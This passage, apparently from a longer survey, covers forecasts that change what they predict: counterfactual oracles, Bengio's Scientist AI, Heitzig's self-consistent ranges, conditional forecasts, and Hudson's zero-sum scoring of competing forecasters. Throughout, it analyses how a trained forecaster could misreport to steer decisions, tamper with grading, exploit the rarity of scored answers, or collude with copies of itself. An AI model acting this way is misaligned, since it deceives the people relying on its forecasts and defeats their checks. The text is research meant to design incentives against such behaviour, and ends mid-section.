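The proof assumes that an erased answer stays erased. Hudson and Treutlein doubt that operators would accept this for a question they care about. The operators would probably rephrase the question, break it into parts or ask again until they got an answer, and the oracle would then be scored on an outcome that its forecasts had influenced.

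Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting an erased question to a second oracle, and the bank example shows the problem. Suppose that after an erasure the newspaper asks a backup oracle and almost always prints its answer. If depositors see no forecast when the backup's answer is also erased, the backup's best answer is 20%, and printing it makes the chance of a run 15.8%. The first oracle is scored only when its own answer is erased, so its best answer is now 15.8%. When depositors read that answer, the chance falls to 12.9%. With two backups, the first oracle's best answer is about 12.9%, and each extra backup brings it closer to the fixed point at 10%. If the chance without any forecast had been 70%, adding backups would have moved the answer towards 90%.

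Asking twice causes trouble when the second answer changes the event, but it isn't always harmful. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle* considers a person who will succeed at something unless an oracle predicts failure. The backup predicts success, because that is what happens when nobody hears a prediction, and the person then succeeds.

The operators could commit in advance to going without a forecast after an erasure. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, drew a proposal for "erasure insurance". The operator would set money aside to compensate clients who get no forecast, and after an erasure would stop using oracles until the forecast period was over. This could work for a business that sells routine forecasts, but it is hard to believe that a government would keep such a promise during a banking crisis.

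One participant in the contest noted that an oracle could not warn of a disaster severe enough to disable its feedback. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance, and half of such disasters would prevent the outcome from being recorded. Among the cases where the outcome is recorded, disasters make up 0.05 out of 0.95, so the answer with the best expected score is 5.3%. If every such disaster prevented recording, that answer would be 0%.

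### Several oracles, or one oracle over many rounds

Two oracles can undo each other's erasures even if nobody asks a question twice. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each running a counterfactual oracle and asking it about semiconductor prices. When one company erases an answer, traders still see the other's. In the bank example, each oracle's best answer would be the chance of a run after depositors read the other's forecast. The two forecasts settle only at a fixed point, which is 10%, 60% or 90%. A single random draw that erased both answers would bring the forecasts back to 20%, but the rival companies would have to agree to share it.

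The oracles might also help each other score better. If one announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 94.6%, and a second oracle whose answer is erased can then forecast 94.6% and expect a Brier score of 0.051 instead of 0.160. The first oracle could gain only if the second did the same for it on another question, so training that scores each question separately doesn't directly reward this cooperation. A system that reasons about how similar systems will behave might still cooperate in this way.

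Low-bandwidth oracles have a related problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers, put by operators who trust only messages of up to five bits. The operators could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But two harmless halves might form a dangerous message together, and if neither half can be scored without the other, both oracles could benefit from sending such a message. The operators should score the first half before they ask for the second, and if they can't, they shouldn't split the question.

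A single oracle can have the same incentive across time if its total score over a year matters, because a forecast that people read in January could make February's questions easier. Announcing 100% instead of 20% worsens the expected Brier score after an erasure by 0.64. The oracle would still gain overall if people reading the forecast made just seven later questions easier by 0.1 each. Making erasures rarer doesn't remove this incentive, because it shrinks the expected loss and the later gain almost equally. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require every question to be a separate task with its own reward. Choosing between models by their yearly totals would break this rule, much as selection between learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

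### What a trained model would learn

Wei Dai lists several problems that the design leaves unsolved, including that a trained model may have learned to pursue something other than its reward. A model that optimises for a small real error would behave identically to one that optimises for a small recorded error, until the second found a way to tamper with the grading.

Unlike archived questions, erasures can distinguish a model that ignores its influence from one that exploits it. On a live question about the bank, the first says 20% and the second says 100%. If an erasure follows, their Brier scores differ widely. The random draw also comes after the answer. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* stresses this order because any question may then turn out to be a training question. A model that can't predict the draw therefore can't limit its honesty to the answers that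 will be scored.

But the random draw catches rare dishonesty slowly. If a model misreports on one question in a thousand and 1% of answers are erased and scored, a misreport is scored only once in every 100,000 questions on average. A model that had its own reason to want a particular bank to fail could take that risk. The design removes one reason to influence events but doesn't test for others.

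It also doesn't help to score read answers at zero if the developer rewards them in some other way. If a company keeps whichever version of the oracle earns the most from trading, the profits come entirely from answers that someone read and acted on, so the selection again favours versions that influence events. The same can happen if a customer only checks the forecasts against outcomes. Events that the oracle puts at 20% might happen 15.8% of the time once people have read the forecast, and a customer who saw this record might switch to a forecaster that steers events. A fair test of the oracle's calibration has to use only the erased answers.

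### Where the design is useful

Counterfactual oracles best suit questions that come up often, resolve quickly, can be checked by a program and can occasionally go unanswered without much harm. One entry in the contest proposed giving the oracle every question on Metaculus due to resolve by a certain date and, if its answers were erased, scoring it with the points its forecasts would have won. A single draw decides whether the whole batch is erased, so an erased forecast can't leak through the answer to a related question. Patient risk scores also fit, since withholding one patient's score usually has little effect on another's.

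An oracle can usefully predict the effects of a decision, such as whether a medical treatment will work, only if the operators also commit to carrying out that decision after an erasure. For a funder choosing among many research teams, Armstrong suggests promising to pick two teams at random after an erasure, support both for a year and compare them, which is affordable if the grants are small. The oracle then predicts which team would most consistently do better than the others.

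The design is least suitable for a rare event that everyone is watching, such as a national election. There are too few elections to learn from, other forecasts would replace an erased answer, and the answer describes a world in which voters haven't read it. A forecast of tomorrow's rain is equally correct whether or not anyone reads it, but erasures are unnecessary there because the forecaster can't change the weather.

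## Training that ignores the effects of forecasts, and answers given as ranges

A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to steer events because its operators score it only on answers that nobody reads. *Consequence-invariant training* also removes this incentive, but lets people read every answer. The effects of the model's published forecasts never influence its reward, its updates or the choice of which version to keep.

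The most developed design of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which they published in July 2026, gives a formal safety argument for the design's central component, the predictor. They call the predictor disinterested because it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

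### A fixed dataset and a fixed target

The developers fix the dataset before training starts. Most of it is text people have written, each piece labelled with its source. For example, the dataset records "the Earth is flat" as a claim made by a particular person or group. A much smaller part consists of measurements, proofs and program outputs, which the developers label as facts. These labels are meant to let a user ask whether something is true, rather than what people would say about it.

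The target of training is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating some initial beliefs on the data. Suppose two theories about a bank start out equally plausible. Under one, a run happens in 10% of months, and under the other, in 40%. The dataset records a single month, with no run. Such a month has a 90% chance under the safer theory and 60% under the other, so the safer theory's probability rises from 50% to 60%. The posterior chance of a run next month is then

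$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 22\%.$$

The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from this posterior. An answer of 30% is 8 points too high whether or not the bank later fails, so the predictor can't improve its score by frightening depositors.

The design removes the predictor's stake in what happens after it answers, but the predictor is still scored on how well it explains what the dataset already records. That remaining stake should make its probabilities accurate. Forecasters trained on archived questions are in a similar position, but Bengio and colleagues also add rules about how developers choose between versions of the predictor, and they train it to answer questions about its own influence.

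### Asking what an answer would cause

To forecast a bank run correctly, the predictor has to account for how depositors will react to its forecast. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating a published answer as an *intervention*, as if someone had set the number by hand. Normally, a 90% forecast of a run from a trusted source is evidence that the bank is already weak. A number set by hand is not evidence about the bank's accounts, but it can still frighten depositors. The predictor should therefore update its estimate of what happens next, but not its estimate of the bank's current condition.

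The predictor can then answer hypothetical questions about how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper announced a given forecast. With the reaction function used earlier, the chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper announces 10%, 15.8% if it announces 20%, and 90% if it announces 90%. Each question has one correct answer, even though the reaction function has three fixed points. The *scaffold*, which is ordinary computer code around the predictor, searches for forecasts that would still be correct once announced and selects which to publish.

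The scaffold also estimates whether publishing an answer would cause harm. As before, suppose the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing, which is odds of 1 to 4. Announcing 90% would make the odds 9 to 1, a 36-fold increase. Announcing 60% would increase them sixfold, and announcing 10% would lower them. If the scaffold withholds any answer that would at least double the odds of a run, it would publish only the 10% forecast. The system as a whole therefore favors some outcomes over others, but people have written that preference into code that others can inspect.

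When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish the forecast with the smallest mismatch. This rule selects 50% for the government that prevents a disaster only if the forecast is 50% or more. No disaster follows, so the forecast is 50 points too high, but no other forecast has a smaller mismatch.

It is hard to know whether the hypothetical answers are right. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. A newspaper's record covers only the forecasts it has announced. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This could teach the predictor what an intervention is, but the predictor would still have to work out how real depositors behave.

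### The safety bound

Training might still produce a predictor that gives false answers to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the harm check in place, publishing its answers rather than nothing would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a permitted amount.

Their theorem gives an upper bound on the chance that training produces such a predictor. If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, the chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million. The proof is simple algebra, so the conclusion is only as good as the assumptions that the share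 and the factor are both small.

The case for rarity is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In a real network, one systematic bias, such as underestimating gradual harm, could produce thousands of these errors together.

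Some harms also take far fewer mistakes. In the bank example, two false answers could be enough. One is that a run is 85% likely if the newspaper prints nothing, and the other is that announcing 10% would not leave the chance at 10%. The scaffold would then select 60% as the safest self-consistent forecast and publish it, raising the real chance of a run from 20% to 60%. The rarity argument is much weaker here, and Bengio and colleagues restrict it to harms that need many errors or very large ones.

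The argument that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors rests on consequence invariance, which means that training ignores the effects of forecasts. If a predictor's reward doesn't depend on whether a bank failed after its forecast, training can't directly reward it for making banks fail. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if they happened to share a feature that training rewards, such as fitting the data well.

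Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. If the labels of equally likely futures are swapped, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled copy the same way. Rewarding forecasts that help one particular candidate win an evenly balanced election would fail this test. But rewarding forecasts that make the election predictable could pass, because making either candidate 90% likely to win would earn the same reward. The design therefore also needs its explicit ban on feedback from deployment. The paper leaves the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

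Researchers cannot directly calculate either number in the bound. They could show that dangerous predictors are common by finding many of them, but failing to find any would not prove that they are rare. Random sampling reveals little about the predictors that matter most, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well.

### How the effects of forecasts could return

The ban on feedback applies to one training run at a time. If a bank run follows a forecast of 90%, developers may add both facts to the dataset for the next version. This doesn't reward the version that made the forecast, and it can help the next one learn how depositors react. But the dataset has to include the forecast, because without it the next version might conclude that the bank was unsound all along.

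Choosing between versions by their live records is a bigger risk, and it can favour harmful forecasts even when every forecast is honest. Suppose two versions of the system publish only self-consistent forecasts, but for banks like this one, the first announces 60% and the second 90%. A company comparing their live records would keep the second, which has the better Brier score but causes more runs. The rule that developers may compare versions only on fixed data prevents this, but a company would struggle to follow it if customers judged the company by its live record.

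#### Scale and progress so far

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for every statement that people can express in words, so the design approximates it with a neural network. A second component suggests possible explanations, and the network estimates their probabilities. The accuracy results assume that the network gets close to the posterior with enough computation, but don't specify how much is enough. Even the exact posterior could be wrong about a danger that barely appears in the data.

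The safety paper is theoretical. It lists what the labelling of sources must achieve but includes no finished algorithm for it and no trained predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio said that LawZero, the nonprofit he leads, planned to experiment with training models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and with fine-tuning larger existing models. Fine-tuning is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, because the model doesn't start from random weights and has already learned to imitate people. Bengio said that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about 35 million from philanthropy. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

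#### Critics and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as AI systems built to act. It also expresses doubt that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids the second problem because the predictor explicitly represents its own published answers and their effects.

The broader worry is that a system trained to reduce prediction error might develop the goal of making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that changing the world never lowers the error in their training, because the dataset is fixed. This removes the reward, but it doesn't settle how the predictor will behave once its answers affect people. Training on archived questions leaves the same gap. To address it, the proposal relies on dangerous predictors being rare. Requiring explanations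 in plain language should make some hidden goals easier to spot, though Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, objected that an honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask which action would best achieve a goal and then take it. Bengio agreed and plans to build agents this way, with the same network estimating both the chance of success and the chance of harm. Forecasts can be used similarly, since someone who can ask how each possible announcement would affect a bank can pick the one that suits them. The safety argument covers goals that arise inside the predictor but not misuse by people.

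### Choosing between forecasts that would all come true

In the interview, Bengio gave the example of an AI so trusted that voters elect whichever candidate it predicts will win. Either prediction would be correct. In his design, the scaffold chooses between such answers using criteria that people wrote down in advance. In a 2026 paper, Heitzig proposes a rule that gives the oracle no choice.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. An answer of 10%, 80% or 90% would each be correct once announced, although 80% is unstable, like 60% in the bank example. The founder's question doesn't determine which of the three to report, but the choice could decide whether her company survives. The Brier score doesn't determine the choice either, because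 10% and 90% get the same score, as they did for the bank.

Heitzig's solution is to report a set of probabilities. Requiring only that the set include the chance of success after the announcement is too weak. The set containing only 10% meets this requirement, and so does the set containing only 90%, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0% to 100% also meets it but gives the founder no information.

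Readers might focus on one part of the set and act as if that part were the whole answer, so Heitzig proposes a stronger condition. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when readers act on some part of it. This includes the empty part, which stands for getting no answer. If the start-up has a 40% chance without a forecast, every strongly self-consistent set must include 40%, which rules out a set containing only 10% or only 90%.

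#### Why there is always a smallest set

A set of probabilities is *closed* if acting on any subset of it, including the empty one, leads to a probability that is also in the set. The full range from 0% to 100% is closed, so at least one closed set exists. Consider the set of probabilities that all closed sets share. Any subset of this shared set is also a subset of every closed set, so the probability it leads to belongs to all of them. The shared set is therefore closed, and it is the smallest closed set.

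Some part of the smallest closed set also leads to each probability in it. If we removed every probability that no part of the set leads to, the remaining set would still be closed. No smaller closed set exists, so there are no such probabilities to remove. The smallest closed set is therefore strongly self-consistent, and since every strongly self-consistent set is closed, it is also the smallest strongly self-consistent set. This is a case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which, unlike Simon's argument for fixed points, doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous.

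#### The interval result

Such a set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be a single interval. Suppose that announcing a higher number never lowers the chance of success, and that the chance changes continuously with the number announced. Suppose also that announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those its individual numbers would produce. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the chance without a forecast to the fixed point reached by asking repeatedly.

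In the start-up example, Heitzig gives a formula for how the founder reacts to a single number. The chance is 40% without a forecast. Announcing 40% makes it 31%, announcing 31% makes it 23%, and further rounds give 17%, 14% and 12%, approaching 10%. If readers respond to a range as they would to its midpoint, the conditions hold and the oracle should report 10% to 40%. On the same assumption, the bank also gets a useful answer: if the chance of a run is 20% when nobody reads a forecast, the smallest interval is 10% to 20%.

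Heitzig also tries a version in which wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success back towards 40%. The conditions for the interval result then no longer hold, and the smallest set consists of every value from 10% to about 26% plus scattered points up to 40%.

### What a range costs

A self-consistent range may not help with a decision. An investor who will invest only if the chance of success is above 25% learns little from "10% to 40%". If readers respond to the midpoint, the chance after this announcement is about 18%. The oracle could calculate that number, but announcing it would change the chance again. The answer also harms the founder, whose chance would have been 40% if she hadn't asked. Heitzig accepts such effects and tries only to remove the oracle's discretion.

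The smallest interval also leaves out the hopeful forecasts of 80% and 90%. Heitzig offers a more balanced variant that must include every self-consistent forecast, but for the start-up its interval is as wide as 10% to 90%. Someone has to decide in advance whether to report the smaller range or the more complete one.

The rule also leaves some room for manipulation, because the range depends on the oracle's estimates. If the oracle estimates the start-up's chance without a forecast at 79%, the smallest interval is 10% to 79%, but at 81% it is 81% to 90%. An oracle that wanted the company to succeed could give the higher range by exaggerating its estimate by two points. Heitzig's rule therefore needs an honest predictor, which is what Bengio and colleagues are trying to build.

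Scoring rules cannot easily elicit honest ranges. A scoring rule gives a range one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If people with precise beliefs can never expect a better score by reporting a range instead, then by the geometry of proper scores, some single number scores at least as well as the range in both cases, so nobody gains by giving a range.

Heitzig avoids this problem by scoring single probabilities. A network estimates the chance of success after each possible announcement, and a separate search uses these estimates to build the range. Developers can then give the network a log score for its estimate for the announced range. But this score uses the outcome of a live forecast, which Bengio and colleagues keep out of the current training run. Because the network's estimates help determine the range, and the range affects the company, Heitzig requires that training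 never adjust the network according to which range the search selected. Even then, outcomes can correct only the estimate for the announced range, while the smallest set also depends on what would have followed every other possible range.

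## Conditional forecasts and competition between forecasters

A published forecast often changes an event because someone reads it and then makes a different decision. That reader could instead ask for *conditional forecasts*, which state how likely the event is under each action they might take. In the earlier example, the government prevents a disaster only if the forecast is 50% or more. No single forecast can be correct, but the forecaster can correctly say that the disaster is certain if the government does nothing and impossible if it acts. Both conditional forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides, so the forecaster has no reason to adjust either number to make it come true. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

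This works only if the forecast affects the event solely through the action named in the condition. Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that if the forecast can affect the event in another way, there may be no correct conditional forecast. For example, a newspaper might forecast the chance of a bank run with and without a government guarantee. Depositors read the newspaper too, and a high forecast for "no guarantee" could frighten them into withdrawing their money. Conditioning on what depositors do would leave nothing to forecast, because their withdrawals are the bank run.

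A conditional forecast also has to describe what the action causes. Governments tend to impose social distancing when they expect infections to rise, so the forecast "many infections if the government acts" could be accurate and still be a bad reason not to act. Boeken and colleagues assume that no hidden factor, such as this expected rise, affects both the action and the outcome.

### Talking down the better action

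Even when every conditional forecast has a correct answer, the forecaster can influence which action the decision maker takes. Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. A decision maker has two actions available, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. They take the action with the higher forecast chance of success, and the forecaster receives the log score for that action only, because nobody sees how the other would have turned out.

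An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%. The decision maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better action and an honest 25% for the other. The decision maker now takes the worse action, and the expected score is

$$0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.75\ln 0.75 = -0.562.$$

The forecaster gains because failure is easier to predict when its probability is 75% than when it is 50%. The false forecast isn't penalized, since it concerns an action that the decision maker never takes, so the forecaster's record would look perfectly calibrated.

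Hudson gives a medical example with higher stakes. Certain intensive-care patients have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to give the extra care, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the expected score improves to 0.09.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule can reliably prevent this when a decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any score. The convex curve $G$ from earlier, which gives the expected reward for an honest forecast, shows why such rules fail. For a symmetric rule, the curve is symmetric around 50% and has its lowest point there. Every symmetric, strictly proper rule therefore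 gives a higher expected reward for an honest forecast of the 25% action than for one of the 50% action.

When there are only two outcomes, an asymmetric rule can solve the problem. Under the Brier reward with a bonus of 1 for success, described earlier, an honest forecaster expects a reward of 0.25 for the better action and 0.0625 for the worse one. The decision maker only has to say which outcome is better. With many outcomes, they would have to put a value on each, and Hudson argues that the difficulty of doing so is a central problem in making AI systems pursue what people want.

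Boeken and colleagues prove that if there are no limits on how readers can react to forecasts, even the forecast for the action they take may be false. Suppose a manager distrusts forecasts that are nearly certain. She hires a developer who has a 99% chance of finishing on time only if the forecast for him is exactly 90%, and otherwise hires someone with a 50% chance. A forecaster who reports 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.018, compared with 0.25 for an honest report.

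### Choosing at random among all the actions

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), remove the incentive by having the decision maker sometimes take each action at random. The decision maker also divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. If $d_a$ is the probability of action $a$ and $S_a$ is the expected score of the forecast for it, the forecaster expects

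$$\sum_a d_a\,\frac{S_a}{d_a} = \sum_a S_a.$$

Dividing the score by the probability of the action taken cancels that probability in the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. Suppose the decision maker takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. In the Othman and Sandholm example, an honest forecaster then has an expected score of −1.255, and one who gives the better action a falsely low forecast has an expected score of −1.479. Without the division, the dishonest forecaster would still score higher, at −0.566 against −0.692.

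Forecasters have a strict reason to report what they believe only if every action, including terrible ones, has some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker never takes an action, a forecaster who gives it a 10% chance of success and one who gives it 90% face identical payments under any scoring formula.

Payments can also be large when the decision maker takes an unlikely action. Suppose a forecast can earn at most 100 dollars before the payment is divided by the action's probability. If the decision maker takes an action that had a 1% chance of being chosen, they may owe 10,000 dollars. With ten actions and a budget of 10,000 dollars, each action needs a probability of at least 1%, so the decision maker will pass over the best one at least 9% of the time. Chen and colleagues imagine a project manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers to keep the forecasters honest,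 and they call this "simply not credible behavior".

A hospital would have to withhold useful care from some patients at random. This is harsher than using the hold-out groups described earlier, whose patients could still receive all the usual treatments. In training, an action with a 1% chance yields, on average, one scored forecast per 100 decisions. But the method gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every action, which a decision maker may want when several options are close.

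### Paying the forecaster a share of the result

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), an expert recommends an action and receives a payment proportional to how well it turns out for the decision maker. The expert is like someone who owns 1% of a project and so has the same reason to choose the best plan as the owner of the other 99%.

The expert can also reveal a probability by choosing how many shares to buy at a rising price. Suppose a share pays one dollar if the project succeeds, and $x$ shares cost $x^2/2$ dollars in total. The marginal price is then $x$ dollars per share, so an expert who expects success with probability $q$ buys $q$ shares and expects a profit of $q^2/2$ dollars. The expected profit is 12.5 cents for the action with a 50% chance of success and about 3 cents for the one with a 25% chance, so the expert does best by recommending the better action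 and buying half a share, which reveals the 50%. The profit is $x - x^2/2$ after a success and $-x^2/2$ after a failure, exactly half the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train models to state their confidence in their answers.

The decision maker has to put a value on every outcome and can't give the expert a strict incentive to report anything except the average value of the recommended action. Suppose a firm's best plan is equally likely to bring in nothing, one million dollars or two million, and its other plan will certainly bring in nothing. An expert rewarded only by the Brier score would recommend the worthless plan, because its result is perfectly predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is general. The firm can reward the expert for correctly reporting an average of one million dollars, but not for also reporting whether that million is guaranteed or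 a gamble, unless it is willing to risk a bad recommendation.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem when the decision maker knows that no two actions are nearly equal in value. On a scale where 0 is nothing and 1 is two million dollars, the firm's plans are worth 0.5 and 0 on average. If the firm knows that the average values of any two plans differ by more than 0.2, it can pay the expert the value of the result plus 0.2 times a proper score that runs from 0 to 1. The score can add at most 0.2, which is less than the expert would lose on average by recommending the worse plan. Once the expert has recommended the better plan, it gets the highest expected score only by describing that plan's possible results honestly.

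Paying in shares deliberately gives the forecaster a stake in the event. This is useful if an AI system can help the project succeed, but the system might also gain by tampering with the recorded profits. Hudson warns that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or their ability to report it. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, in general none should be able to profit from the project's failure. They also find that the firm may have to pay an expert whose information turned out to be useless.

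### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues also propose estimating how much of the expected score is due to the event's unpredictability, and subtracting it. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability $p$ for an action, the decision maker takes that action in $n$ similar cases, and the event happens in a share $\hat r$ of them. For the Brier score, the penalty is

$$(\hat r - p)^2 - \frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n-1}.$$

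If a forecaster predicts that patients given extra care have a 20% chance of dying, and three of ten die, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.023 = −0.013. A single penalty can be negative, but the average over many such groups of patients is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance. The forecaster no longer benefits when the event is easy to predict.

The formula needs at least two cases for each action taken, so a single outcome isn't enough. This agrees with the earlier result that no strictly proper scoring rule can make a forecaster indifferent to how likely an event is. The method therefore suits patient risk scores much better than national elections.

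It also gives only a weak reason to be honest about actions the decision maker doesn't take. In the Othman and Sandholm example, the expected penalty is zero whether the forecaster is honest or understates the better action's prospects. The score no longer rewards the lie, but a forecaster with some other reason to prefer the worse action could lie without increasing its expected penalty.

Another option is to score forecasts of something that the decision can't affect. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such stand-in outcomes among the remedies. A manager choosing between two developers could give both a trial task and score forecasts of how they do on it, although this tests only how well the forecaster predicts performance on trial tasks.

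### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, needs neither random decisions nor a value for every outcome. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i,y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_j,y).$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasters, $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, and $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast for the action taken. The scores always add up to zero. An easily predicted action improves everyone's score under $s$, so it gives nobody an advantage.

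The decision maker also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main result, the decision maker takes the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action with the best one. The table applies this rule to the Othman and Sandholm example with two forecasters, Ann and Bob. A forecaster who lies reports 20% for the better action.

| | Both honest | Only Ann lies | Both lie |
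|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success of the action taken | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Ordinary log scores (Ann, Bob) | −0.693, −0.693 | −0.916, −0.693 | −0.562, −0.562 |
| Zero-sum scores (Ann, Bob) | 0, 0 | −0.223, +0.223 | 0, 0 |

Adding a second forecaster does not by itself ensure honesty. Under the ordinary log score, both forecasters do better when both lie, and if one then switched to honesty, its score would fall from −0.562 to −0.693. Under the zero-sum score, a forecaster that switches to honesty while the other keeps lying gains 0.223.

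#### The proof and the uniqueness theorem

Hudson's proof concerns equilibria, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. With two forecasters, each can always score zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect zero in any equilibrium.

Suppose Ann exaggerates the worse action's chance of success to 60%, and the decision maker takes it. Bob can honestly report 25% for that action without changing the decision, because the rule uses the more favourable forecast. His forecast is more accurate than Ann's, so he expects to gain 0.253. If Ann instead understates the better action's chance of success, Bob can report it honestly. The decision maker then chooses that action, and Bob again expects a positive score. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action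 and both forecasters report its chance of success honestly.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule gives these incentives for all decision-maker preferences only if it is a zero-sum score of this kind, plus at most a term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. A developer is therefore unlikely to create the right incentives by accident, for example by running several models and rewarding each for its own accuracy.

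Forecasters have only a weak reason to be honest about actions that the decision maker doesn't take. To get accurate forecasts for several actions, the decision maker can choose among them at random. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this approach can leave out any action that would be unacceptable if the true probabilities of its outcomes were known.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough to include every choice the forecasts might influence. For example, someone who asks only which restaurant to visit may still let the forecasts influence what they order. This detail can make the list long, but Hudson shows that a decision maker can search it by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,024 options need about ten comparisons.

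#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true chances of each outcome based on the action and eight background variables. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose actions whose forecasts looked good. Hudson deliberately let training credit the forecaster for influencing that choice.

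With ordinary training, forecasts became most accurate for the actions the decision maker took. But accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more the forecaster gained by keeping the decision maker away from it, and the less incentive it had to correct the forecast. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

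Hudson created the competition in two ways. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. This version says little about competition. Let $D_a$ be the probability of action $a$, and let $s_a$ and $s'_a$ be the expected scores of the network and its copy. The training objective is

$$\sum_a D_a\,(s_a - s'_a).$$

Changing the decision changes $D_a$, but this doesn't affect the objective while $s_a$ and $s'_a$ are equal. Only the reward for accuracy remains, as if the decision were fixed. Hudson confirms that this version behaves like training on events that the forecasts can't influence.

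In the other version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two different forecasts. In a network that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker, this version removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training without any influence did. Hudson suggests that the forecaster with the more accurate forecast for a neglected action gains when the decision maker takes that action. The main results also held with the Brier score, more forecasters and averaged forecasts. But these networks were tiny and directly optimised for their scores, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would behave.

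#### Forecasters who know different things

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true chances. Without this assumption, a forecaster can gain by steering the decision maker towards an action it understands better than its rival does. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in markets that pay experts for improving on the current forecast. An expert who has information only about developer A may pretend that developer B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and the market pays the expert for that information.

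Suppose Ann and Bob both know that developer B has an 80% chance of finishing on time. Developer A's true chance is 70%, but only Ann knows this, and Bob thinks it is 40%. If both report what they believe, the manager hires B and they tie. If Ann instead claims 81% for A, the manager hires A, the worse developer. Ann's exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score by 0.012, but Bob's error worsens his by 0.09, so she expects to beat him by about 0.078. If Bob had reported 60%, the same lie would have left her 0.002 behind him. The method can therefore tolerate small differences in knowledge, but not one large enough to outweigh the penalty for exaggerating.

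Hudson calls this assumption the main theoretical gap. The forecasters in the toy experiment disagreed slightly without becoming dishonest, but neither had systematically better information.

#### Copies of one model

Using two copies of one model largely solves the problem of unequal knowledge but makes collusion easier. The two forecasters' combined score is always zero, so they can't raise it by colluding, but they also lose nothing by telling the same lie. If both copies wanted the decision maker to take the worse action for reasons unrelated to the score, they could lie together without lowering their scores.

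If one copy lies, the other gains 0.223 by telling the truth, and this incentive is supposed to stop both from lying. But a model that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does may conclude that both will lie or both will be honest, and so expect a score of zero either way. Training that updates one copy while holding the other fixed does reward honesty when the other copy lies, but this doesn't settle how the finished model will reason when it competes against its copy.

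#### Sticking to the rule

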